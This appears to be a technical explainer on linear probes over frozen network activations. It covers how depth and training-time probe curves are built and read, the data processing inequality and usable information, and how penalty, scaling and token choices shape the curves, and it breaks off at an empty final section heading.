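# Linear probes on frozen activations and what per-layer probe curves reveal about learning

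## What is a linear probe, and how is a probe curve made?

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations (internal numbers) of one layer of a neural network, while the network stays unchanged. Its score measures how well a weighted sum of those numbers predicts a label, such as the digit in an image or the part of speech of a word. Researchers usually fit many probes. Plotting the scores of one probe per layer gives a curve over the network's depth, and repeating this at several points in training gives a curve over time. Researchers use these curves to study what a network has learned to represent, and sometimes to find out why its training is going wrong.

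*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the technique to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Several language-processing groups soon applied the idea to the hidden layers of networks. Alain and Bengio (2016) did the same for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and the definition below is theirs.

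### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into a prediction in stages, and each stage is a layer. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers x (the brightness of each pixel, say), multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds some further adjustable numbers, the biases, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. The second layer does the same to the output of the first:

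h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on.

The numbers in hₖ are the activations of layer k for that input. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. The last layer of a classifier is its readout. Grosse, Krishnan and Zhang (2021), in their lecture slides *Linear Models III, Neural Nets I*, describe it as a linear model working on features that the earlier layers compute. A probe is in effect an extra readout attached partway through the network.

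The weights usually start at random values. At each training step, the network makes predictions for a small batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong they were, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A confident correct answer has a loss of almost zero. An even guess between two classes has a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2 (Duke University, *Linear Predictors, Part 2*, 2021), and a probability of 0.01 on the correct label gives a loss of about 4.6.

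A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one training step. Checkpoints let researchers study the network as it was at each of those steps without retraining it. Pythia, a family of language models built for this kind of research, has 154 checkpoints per model size. *PolyPythias* (2025) lists one before training starts, ten at doubling intervals from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Checkpoints in other series are spaced further apart. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens (word pieces) of training, using models from the OLMo and LLM360 families.

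### The probe itself

Take the activations hₖ of layer k and a label with D possible values. Alain and Bengio's probe computes

softmax(W hₖ + b),

where W and b belong to the probe alone. The product W hₖ + b gives one score per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one and can serve as probabilities. Suppose a layer has just two units, with activations (2, 1) for some photograph, and the probe has weights (1, −0.5) for "animal" and (−0.5, 1) for "no animal", with zero biases. The two scores are 1.5 and 0, and the softmax gives "animal" a probability of 0.82. If the photograph does show an animal the cross-entropy loss is 0.20, and if it doesn't the loss is 1.70. Fitting the probe means adjusting its weights until the average of such losses over the training examples is as low as possible.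 The form has hardly changed in ten years: *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) fits the same W h + b to every layer of a video network.

A linear probe computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations, so one activation's effect on the score can't depend on another activation. This limits which labels the probe can predict. If a label is true exactly when one of two switches is on and the other is off, no linear rule on the two switch positions gets all four cases right, even though the positions fully determine the label. A linear rule can get all four right if the product of the two positions is added as a third input. A label is linearly accessible at a layer when a linear rule predicts it from that layer's activations, on inputs not used to fit the rule.

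A probe must not change the network it measures. Training relies on gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The software computes them by working backwards from the loss through every layer that contributed to it. A probe on layer 3 has its own loss, and by default the software would send gradients from that loss back into layers 1 to 3. Training would then change those layers to suit the probe, and a high score would partly be a product of the measurement. Alain and Bengio therefore block the gradient where the probe attaches. Their diagrams mark this point with a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction. Inception v3, one of the image networks they studied, has an auxiliary classifier on a side branch that looks much like a probe, but its gradient isn't blocked, so it helps to train the network.

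The other feature of a linear probe is that its loss is a convex function of its weights, so any minimum that the fitting procedure finds is a global one. The Duke notes prove this for two classes by showing that the loss never curves downwards. Its curvature in any direction v is the average over examples of s(1 − s)(v·h̃)², where s is the probability the probe assigns and h̃ is the activation vector with a 1 appended for the bias, and none of these factors can be negative. Two probes fitted to the same activations and labels should therefore reach the same lowest training loss wherever they start, which is not guaranteed for a deep network. Alain and Bengio gave the lack of convexity as a drawback of probes with several layers.

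The guarantee covers only the loss on the examples used for fitting, so a probe can reach the optimum there and still do badly on new inputs. If some linear rule separates the training examples perfectly, the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow and no finite setting is best, so the resulting probe depends on when fitting stops.

### From activations to a curve

The first step is to choose the label that the probe will predict. Alain and Bengio mostly used the classes that the network was already learning to predict, but they point out that any label can be used. Belinkov's notation distinguishes the network's task and training data from the probe's labelled dataset. For example, a probe can be trained to predict parts of speech from the activations of a network trained to judge the sentiment of reviews.

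*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a preprint, applies the whole routine to OLMo-2 1B, a language model with 16 layers. The main dataset has 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Each label indicates whether a sentence is the morally loaded one in its pair.

Next the researcher loads one checkpoint, runs every sentence through it, and stores each layer's outputs, which are the frozen activations. A language model produces one vector of activations per token, so the researcher has to reduce each sentence to a single vector. Reblitz-Richardson averages over the sentence, while Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use the last token of a question put to the model. Storing the activations saves time because fitting a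 probe requires many passes over the same examples. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second by running them through ResNet-50, a large image network, but 6,000 a second by reading stored activations from disk. Storing the activations also blocks gradients automatically, because the stored numbers have no connection back to the model's weights.

The stored examples then go into separate sets: one to fit the probe, often one to choose settings, and one to score it. Near-duplicates have to stay in the same set. For example, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) divides its driving scenes by town, with eight for training, a ninth for validation and a tenth for the test, so a probe can't score well by recognising a street it has already seen.

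The researcher fits one probe to each layer's training activations, scores each probe on the held-out examples, and repeats this for every checkpoint. Reblitz-Richardson used 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, which required 592 probes for one dataset. The computation is light enough that all the experiments ran on a laptop.

A refitted probe is fitted afresh at every checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha also use a probe that is fitted once and then applied unchanged to later checkpoints. Its score can fall merely because the network has rearranged its activations. An online probe is updated alongside the network during training, with its gradient blocked from reaching the network. The probe curves below come from refitted probes unless the text states otherwise. The choices of number of examples, activation scaling and penalty on large weights can also change the curve.

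### Reading the grid

The result is a table with a row for each layer and a column for each checkpoint. Here is an invented example for a three-layer network and the label "this photograph shows an animal". Half the photographs show an animal, so guessing scores 50%. Each entry is the accuracy of one refitted probe on 200 held-out photographs.

| | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
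| Layer 1 | 52% | 55% | 56% |
| Layer 2 | 51% | 57% | 81% |
| Layer 3 | 50% | 79% | 90% |

Each column, read from top to bottom, is a depth curve, which plots probe score against layer for one fixed network. The column for step 10,000 reads 56, 81, 90. Each row, read from left to right, is a training-time curve, which plots probe score against training step for one layer. The row for layer 2 reads 51, 57, 81. With only 200 test photographs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the whole first column is indistinguishable from guessing and the first row is not much better.

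Probes on real networks often score well above chance before training. Alain and Bengio published a small grid of this sort, with probes throughout a handwritten-digit network at the beginning and end of training. Before training, the random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. After training, the error fell at almost every stage from input to output. The column for step 0 gives the untrained baseline, which is the score of the same probes on the same architecture with random weights. Later scores mean little without comparison to this baseline.

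The two directions of the table, layers and checkpoints, are easy to confuse because both seem to run from early to late. Layer order is the order of computation within one forward pass. A photograph goes through layers 1 and 2 a fraction of a second before it reaches layer 3, and the weights of all three layers stay fixed during the pass. Checkpoint order is the order of learning. Ordinary training adjusts all the layers together at every step, so a layer's position doesn't show when it learned something. If a label is readable at layer 5 but not at layer 2, the network computes it later in the forward pass, which doesn't imply that it learned the label later in training.

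In the invented grid, layer 3 becomes readable earlier in training than layer 2, although it comes later in the computation. With 75% as the threshold for "readable", layer 3 passes by step 1,000 and layer 2 only by step 10,000. The last column alone doesn't show this order, because both layers score well there.

Reblitz-Richardson uses separate terms for depth and training time. The "onset layer" is the first layer at which a probe reaches 60% accuracy at a given checkpoint, and the "onset step" is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. One of the preprint's figures plots both depth and training time for a harder label, where the moral sense depends on how words combine (lying to protect a brother, lying to humiliate him). Over training, probe accuracy on kinds of sentence not used to fit the probe rises between roughly step 2,000 and step 9,000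 and then levels off. Over depth, the most readable layers settle at 8 to 10 of 16. The depth result doesn't establish whether layers 1 to 7 finished learning first. To know that, one would have to follow those layers across checkpoints.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Some curves in Reblitz-Richardson's preprint jump from near chance to their plateau between consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and the preprint rightly does not call the jump a true discontinuity. A depth curve describes the model at only one point in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed Pythia-1.4B for which item the prompt had paired with a given name, and the accuracy gap between the best layer and the last layer widened steadily over seven checkpoints, to 0.317.

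### Thermometer or craftsperson

Alain and Bengio compare the probes in such a grid to "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different locations". Each probe's result describes the layer it is attached to. The blocked gradient and the convex fit both support the comparison, since the probe doesn't change the network and its lowest training loss doesn't depend on how it was initialized. Alain and Bengio warn, however, that a probe with too many features can overfit, which makes its measurements meaningless.

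*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) rejects the comparison of probes to thermometers and likens them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A probe is itself a model trained on labelled examples. If the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, whether or not the network has computed anything useful for that task. Belinkov's notation similarly treats the score as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probe's data.

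When layers are compared using the same form of probe, the probe's own contribution to the results cancels out only if it is the same at every layer. Hewitt and Liang doubt that it is, because the word being probed is easier to identify from some layers than from others. They devised control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to measure how much a probe can memorise.

In the invented grid at step 1,000, accuracy rises from 57% at layer 2 to 79% at layer 3. On the thermometer view, this means the network has made animals easier to tell apart from everything else. On the other view, some of the 22 points may come from fitting the probe. Perhaps layer 3 only makes green backgrounds easier to pick out, and the fitting turned those into an animal detector that the network never had.

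## Why do deeper layers often score higher if no layer adds information?

Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so no layer can add information about the input. Yet probes on deeper layers often predict the label better. This puzzle originally led Alain and Bengio to build probes. Their explanation is that layers change the form of the information, and that a linear classifier's score depends on that form.

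### The data processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(A;B), is the average amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Alain and Bengio give the example of a classifier that detects lions in photographs of the savannah. If half the photographs contain a lion, someone who hasn't seen a photograph has one bit of uncertainty about whether it shows a lion, so seeing it can provide at most one bit about the answer.

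Now suppose that C depends on A only through B, as a photocopy of a photocopy depends on the original only through the first copy. Then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B), which is the data processing inequality. For a network with label Y, input X and layers h₁ and h₂, it gives

I(Y;h₂) ≤ I(Y;h₁) ≤ I(Y;X).

A layer loses information about the label when it maps inputs with different labels to the same activations. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, can do this. Since no layer adds information, a plot of mutual information against depth can only stay level or fall.

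In language models, the mutual information between activations and label probably stays level across layers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any fixed number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and coarse rounding could break it, but they also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with matching activations. If the prompt determines the label, so do these activations, and the mutual information is the same as at the input. Probe accuracy in such models can still climb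 from near chance to near 100% over a dozen layers, so it must be measuring something other than mutual information.

The inequality applies to whole layers, though, and a probe often receives only part of one. In a transformer, attention moves information between tokens at every layer. The activations at the last token initially encode only that token and its position. A probe there can improve at deeper layers because attention has brought in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and in that case the mutual information between the label and the probe's input has increased.

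### Usable information

Alain and Bengio also print their lion photograph as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognize a lion from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) turns this kind of observation into a definition of usable information. In its example, an encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone without that computation.

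Their definition therefore starts from a family V of permitted predictors, each of which turns an input x into probabilities for the label. It compares the lowest expected loss that the family can reach with the input and without it:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = the same quantity when f receives no input

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The last line is the usable information. "Inf" is the greatest lower bound, which predictors in the family can approach arbitrarily closely even if none attains it. Xu and colleagues also require that the family can always ignore its input. Linear probes satisfy this, since setting their weights to zero leaves only the biases. Under this condition, usable information is never negative. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor.

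The cross-entropy loss of a linear probe estimates H_V(Y|X), where V is the set of linear softmax classifiers. Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show an animal, and a probe's average loss on held-out photographs is 0.20. Without the photograph, the best possible loss is 0.693, so the probe has extracted about 0.49 nats, or 0.71 bits, of information about the label. The best linear classifier may extract more, because an imperfectly fitted probe has a higher expected loss. Most published curves show accuracy, which is a cruder measure of the same information.

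Processing data can increase usable information, even though the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information, but it increases the usable information for anyone who can read plain text. A hidden layer can likewise increase the information that a linear probe can use.

### A worked example with two switches

In the earlier two-switch example, the label y is 1 when exactly one switch is on, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. If the switches x₁ and x₂ are each on (1) or off (0) independently with probability one half, the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with the label.

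A linear predictor assigns y = 1 the probability σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ converts a score into a probability. With all three parameters at zero, it always predicts one half, and its loss is 1 bit, the same as the best predictor with no input. No other parameter values lower the loss. At zero, the slope of the average loss with respect to w₁ is the average of (½ − y)x₁, which is zero because the label is 1 in exactly half of the cases where the first switch is on. The slope for w₂ is zero for the same reason, and the slope for b is zero because the label is 1 in half of all cases. Since the loss is convex, this point is a global minimum, so the linear family gets 0 bits of information about y from the switches.

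Now add a hidden layer that passes on x₁ and x₂ and has one further unit, h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This unit outputs 1 when both switches are on and 0 otherwise, so h = x₁x₂. The score

c(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4h − 1)

equals c when exactly one switch is on and −c in the other two cases. The loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ᶜ) bits, which is 0.45 at c = 1 and 0.01 at c = 5, and it approaches zero as c grows. Usable information is therefore 1 bit in the limit. Mutual information was 1 bit at the input and is still 1 bit at the hidden layer.

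The ReLU is essential here. If a layer only computes Ax + a, any linear probe on it computes W(Ax + a) + b, which is another linear function of x. Such a layer can't raise the best score a linear rule could reach, although it may make a good rule easier to find from limited data. The choice of V also matters, because predictors that could multiply their inputs would have extracted the full bit from the raw switches.

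Later layers can also make a label less accessible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but low usable information. A rising depth curve therefore needs an explanation, because a falling one would be just as consistent with the fact that no layer adds information.

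### The ResNet-50 curve and the width of its layers

Alain and Bengio's best-known curve comes from the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, each of which adds its result to its own input. They used a trained copy and probed the output of every block for the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These are the probes' errors on validation images:

| Blocks | Inputs to each probe | Error after each block |
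|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls from 0.94 to 0.31, rising only between blocks 7 and 8, from 0.76 to 0.77. Training pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio therefore treat the steady improvement before that layer as a by-product of ordinary training, and were surprised by how regular it was.

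The second column complicates this reading. A block outputs a stack of channels, each a grid with one number per region of the image. The full stack is too large for a convenient probe, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel's grid into a single number. The number of channels doubles three times through the network, so the last probes have eight times as many inputs as the first. A probe with more inputs has more adjustable weights and might score better for that reason alone.

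Width doesn't account for most of the fall in error in the table, though it may account for some of the last part. From block 8 to block 13, every probe has 1,024 inputs, yet the error falls from 0.77 to 0.51. Over the whole network, the error falls by 0.63, of which 0.53 happens between blocks of equal width. The first two doublings of width change the error by 0.01 each, in opposite directions. The third coincides with the largest single drop, from 0.51 to 0.41, and the data can't separate the effect of width there from the effect of the block's computation.

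Pooling also discards the location of each feature, which probably matters more in shallow layers, where a channel may respond to something as simple as an edge. The arrangement of edges could identify a dog's breed much better than a count of them. Part of the rise may come from deeper blocks converting spatial arrangement into channel values that remain after pooling. Blocks 8 to 13 all have the same 14 × 14 grid, so the amount of pooling is constant there too. But the pooled values only summarize each block's output, and the data processing inequality doesn't apply to them because block 9's pooled values aren't a function of block 8's.

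For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept the probes the same size by another method, giving each one 1,000 activations chosen at random from its layer. The curve again improved almost without interruption. But some layers had about 4,000 activations and others more than 400,000, so the probes received very different fractions of their layers. Alain and Bengio admit there was no simple, fair solution.

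### Random layers can produce a rising curve

The improvement along the ResNet-50 curve may not all come from training, because layers with random weights can also lower probe error. In Alain and Bengio's untrained handwritten-digit network, such layers cut it from 8% to 2%, and the first ReLU made the largest difference.

In the switch example, a random ReLU unit might compute ReLU(0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.6), which gives 0 when both switches are off, 0.2 when only the first is on, 0 when only the second is on, and 0.7 when both are on. No additive rule in x₁ and x₂ fits those four values, so the unit supplies some of the missing interaction. If the layer contains enough such units, a linear probe can almost always combine them to solve XOR. Usable information then rises from 0 bits to 1, even though only the probe was trained. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026)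 is part of a line of mathematical work on how random layers can separate classes.

Random layers don't always help. *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (He and Su, 2022) measured class separation layer by layer in deep image classifiers and found that, before training, separation may even get worse with depth. This doesn't contradict the digit result, because the paper used different networks and a measure other than probe error, but it does make the shape of the untrained baseline hard to guess. Probes on untrained text encoders can also score well above chance.

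### How regular is the rise after training?

He and Su's measure is called separation fuzziness. It compares how widely the examples of one class scatter around their own average with how far apart the class averages are:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

SS_w is the within-class scatter matrix and SS_b is the between-class scatter matrix. The plus sign marks a generalised inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Low values of D mean tight, well-separated classes. With one unit and two equally common classes whose averages are +1 and −1, D is the variance within a class.

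They found that in trained classifiers each layer reduces D by roughly the same factor:

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀, with ρ between 0 and 1.

For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ρ was 0.818. D therefore halves about every 3.45 layers and falls to about 2% of its input value by the last hidden layer. In the main experiments, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.

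In the 20-layer network, this pattern began to appear only after about 100 passes through the training data and became clearer up to 600. The lower layers improved faster early in training, and the upper layers caught up later.

Probe accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line when D shrinks by a constant factor. In the example with one unit, suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution. The best linear rule is then wrong 31% of the time when D is 4, 16% when D is 1, 2% when D is ¼ and almost never when D is 1/16. Each step divides D by four, but the last hardly changes the error because there is little left to remove. An accuracy curve can therefore flatten while separation is still improving, which is one possible reason for the flat stretches in supervised image networks.

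"Law" overstates the pattern, which has several exceptions. It disappeared when He and Su removed batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer, and it didn't hold for the language model BERT. He and Su also measured D on the training data, whereas a probe's score should come from held-out examples.

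He and Su call the mechanism behind the pattern perhaps the most pressing open question. They prove that, for a given total reduction in D, equal reductions at every layer make the total least sensitive to a small, equal disturbance in each layer's ratio. This is a reason to want the pattern, but it doesn't explain how training produces it. The *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* offers a simplified physical model in which noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers separate the data equally, the shallow layers separate it more, or the deep layers do.

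### Why language models often peak in the middle

ResNet-50's final layer has to make the 1,000 classes linearly separable, and the probes predict those same classes. A language model's final layer has to predict the next token, so if the probe's label is the topic of a text, training doesn't directly push the last layers to keep the topic linearly accessible.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that use a single vector to represent a text. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Some of the tasks involve clustering or ranking texts rather than linear probing, but they also depend on how directly a layer's activations express a property.

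Changing the label a probe predicts can reverse the curve within a single model. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) fitted a linear regression at each layer to predict the next token, and the unexplained variance fell by a nearly constant factor per layer. When the regression instead predicted the current or previous token from the same activations, the fit got worse with depth. BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in masked words, did not show the pattern for the next token but showed a noisy version of it for masked words. The steady improvement therefore seems to depend on what the model was trained to predict.

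The regularity across many models is striking, but the measurement has a problem. The regression predicts a rather odd quantity, a token's index in the vocabulary list, and tokens with neighbouring indices needn't have anything in common. The effect is also small for some models. GPT-1's factor was about 0.993 per layer, which reduces the unexplained variance by only about 7% over its 12 layers.

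Skean and colleagues attribute the mid-depth peak to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the pieces before it. Their best evidence comes from probing five vision transformers on ImageNet. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four of them (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), but peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts image patches one after another. A mismatch between the training task and the probe's task evidently isn't enough to produce a peak, since BEiT and MAE also have that mismatch: they learn by reconstructing hidden patches.

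Autoregression doesn't explain every case either. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers also outperform the final layer in BERT, which isn't autoregressive. In vision, the evidence comes from a single autoregressive model, which differs from the other four in more than its training objective.

They also found that the token vectors of Pythia, an autoregressive model, become less spread out in its middle layers, while BERT's stay varied throughout. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links this compression to extremely large activations at the first token and proposes that models process text in three phases: they mix information broadly between tokens, compute on the compressed vectors, then refine them for the output. That would explain why tasks that need one vector per text do best at middle layers while text generation benefits from the full depth.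 If Nikolaou and colleagues are right that different prompts still have different activations in these models, compression changes the geometry of the activations without removing information, and a topic that a probe can't recover from the last layer is still there in principle.

### Inferring an order of computation

Researchers also compare depth curves for different labels within one model. If label A becomes readable at layer 10 and label B at layer 20, this may suggest that the network computes A first and then B. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) makes such a comparison for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer language model. The prompts have the form "Calculate: num1+num2 = ", and the probes use the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

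Probes could read the type of expression (a+b, b+a or a+a) by about layer 14, even when they were fitted to two-digit numbers and tested on four-digit ones. Probes for carries and for the sum reached nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19, while probes for the separate digits of the answer reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. Yan also applied the model's own readout to intermediate layers (the logit lens) and found that the correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan concludes that the model recognises the structure of the problem, computes carries and sums, forms an abstract representation of the result and then prepares the output. Yan takes this as support for the view that the model computes answers rather than memorising them.

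The conclusion holds only if a label becomes linearly accessible at the layer where the network computes it. XOR shows why that might fail. Layer 12 could encode a carry nonlinearly, and a linear probe would find it only after a later layer had recoded it linearly. The first layer where a linear probe can read the label is therefore at best an upper limit on where the information appears.

The probed position matters too. The model may process the digits at their own tokens in early layers and pass the result to the last token only in later layers. The sum probes stayed near chance up to about layer 8, which could mean that the model hadn't yet done any addition or that the relevant information hadn't yet reached the end of the prompt. Probing the other tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that only interventions on the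 activations could show whether the model relies on these features.

The labels are also less distinct than they look. Yan always takes a to be larger than b, so telling a+b from b+a means judging which number is larger. The probe's training set had 5,000 examples of each of those two types and only 72 of a+a. By layer 14, the probe is therefore mostly detecting a comparison of size, which is narrower than the structure of a formula.

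A similar problem affects the sums. Yan's sum probes choose among ten consecutive values, such as 500 to 509. These values differ only in their last digit, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being added, so no carrying is needed. Probes read both carries and sums with near-perfect accuracy by layer 19, but this is not evidence that the model builds the sum from the carries. The sum curves even start to rise before the carry curves, around layer 8 rather than layer 14.

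By the same reasoning, the probe for sums from 500 to 509 is a probe for the last digit of the answer, and it succeeds by layer 19. Yan's separate digit probes, including the one for the last digit, level off only after about layer 28. The same digit therefore seems to become decodable at two different depths. However, the two datasets differ in size and in the range of their sums. Each sum probe had about 3,200 examples available for fitting and each digit probe had about 800, while each layer supplies 4,096 activations. With so few examples per activation, a probe can easily fit its training set and fail on new problems, so some of the nine-layer gap may come from overfitting.

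## How far does the curve depend on how the probe is fitted?

Researchers fitting a probe choose how many training examples to use, which activations the probe receives, how to scale them, how heavily to penalise large weights, when to stop fitting and how to score the result. These choices can change the probe curve even when the network stays the same. A choice that changes every score by the same amount only moves the curve up or down, but most of these choices affect some layers or checkpoints more than others, so they can also change its shape.

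### Which activations the probe receives

The first layers of Inception v3 output a few million numbers per image, counting every channel at every position. A probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes needs 1,000 weights per input, so a probe with a million inputs would have a billion weights and take up about 4 gigabytes. Alain and Bengio therefore limited each probe to a fixed random set of 1,000 activations. This was a quarter of the smallest layer but only about one in 426 of the largest layer's 426,320 activations. They call this an unfair advantage for the small layers, but add that 13 of the 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 activations. Among those 13, the share kept differs by a factor of about four at most, so comparisons among them are much safer than comparisons across the whole network.

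How much a random subset hurts the probe depends on how the layer spreads its information. If a single activation carries the label, the subset includes it with probability 1/4 in the smallest layer and 1/426 in the largest. If thousands of neighbouring positions carry almost the same value, the choice of subset hardly matters. A single curve doesn't show which case holds, but refitting the probe on several random subsets would.

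Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, probed how a language model reacts to errors planted in its written reasoning. They reduced 10,752 activations to 128 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. This makes every probe the same size, but it also discards any information about the label that lies along directions of low variance. The share of variance that 128 directions capture can also differ between layers.

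Probing a language model also requires choosing which tokens to use. EleutherAI, a research group, compared probes on the average over all tokens with probes on the last token, using two small Gemma models. Averaging worked better on the MOSAIC datasets, and the last token worked better on the Neurons-In-A-Haystack datasets. This is likely because averaging suits labels to which many tokens contribute. If only one token in 50 carries the label, averaging cuts its contribution to a fiftieth. EleutherAI also tried attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. With eight sets of weights, these mostly beat averaging, but on Neurons-In-A-Haystack they were not clearly better than last-token probes. Since a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, a more flexible probe can evidently do worse because it is harder to fit.

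The choice of token can also change a training-time curve. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The accuracy of probes for a text's authorship changed little at the text's own tokens, but at the last position, where the answer forms, it fell in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. A researcher who probed only the last position might conclude that post-training had erased the information.

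*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) both report that, for several model families, a widely used library returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step but all other layers' activations without it. The last point of a depth curve may therefore differ from its neighbours partly because of this normalisation.

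### Scale, penalty and stopping

Most probes include an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss. This limits overfitting by discouraging large weights. Suppose the activations in a late layer are 8 times as large as those in an early layer but otherwise identical. The late probe can produce the same scores with weights one-eighth the size. The sum of its squared weights is then 1/64 as large, so the same λ gives it 1/64 of the penalty.

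In least-squares regression on a single activation with mean zero and variance s², the penalty shrinks the fitted weight to s²/(s² + λ) of its unpenalised value. With λ = 1, this is one half when s is 1 and 98% when s is 8. Shrinking a single weight doesn't change which class gets the higher score, but with many activations the penalty shrinks the weights on small activations the most, which can change the probe's predictions.

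A shared λ can distort the depth curve in either direction. If λ is too strong for the early layer, the early scores drop and the curve looks steeper than it should. If λ suits the early layer, the late probe has almost no penalty and may overfit, which flattens the curve or makes it fall at the end. Even linear probes can overfit. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) found that the gap between training and test loss on BERT grew as the penalty weakened.

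Standardisation removes this difference in scale by subtracting each activation's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training examples only. It matters when the probe has a penalty or its training stops early. It wouldn't change the predictions of a probe trained to its optimum without a penalty, since the weights can absorb any rescaling. But standardisation also makes an activation that barely varies count as much as one that varies a great deal, which gives the probe more noise to fit if the small variation is mostly noise.

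The strength of the penalty still has to suit the data. Many studies set it through a number called C, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. In the usual software, C multiplies the total loss over all examples, so the same C is in effect a weaker penalty on a larger dataset. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets, and tested several values of C on the hardest case, which had 64,000 training examples and 11 classes. Setting C to 1/64,000 cut one layer's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.418, and Jiang settled on C = 1.

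Choosing C separately for each layer on validation data is a good alternative, provided the range of values is wide enough. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) did this for probes on brain recordings, with seven values from 0.0001 to 100. In 45 of 120 cases the search selected the strongest or weakest penalty tried, so a better value may have been outside the range. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) emphasises that the penalty also affects which direction in activation space a probe finds. Two probes with the same score may therefore rely on different features.

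Stopping training early works much like a penalty, and its effect also depends on the scale of the activations. In least-squares regression, the fraction of the remaining error that each gradient descent step removes is proportional to the activation's variance. With the same small step size, a probe therefore learns 64 times faster on activations that are 8 times larger. After a fixed number of steps, a probe on a late layer may have converged while one on an early layer has barely begun to learn.

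The optimiser matters for the same reason. EleutherAI's averaging probes did better with L-BFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the loss, than with AdamW, a standard optimiser for training networks. Jiang allowed up to 10,000 iterations and rejected a result if the probe at any layer had failed to converge. Alain and Bengio argued that researchers who find the measurements useful shouldn't worry too much about how close the probes are to their optimum. That is sensible for spotting a layer that has failed altogether, but not for comparing neighbouring layers that differ by one point.

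### Splits, seeds and scores

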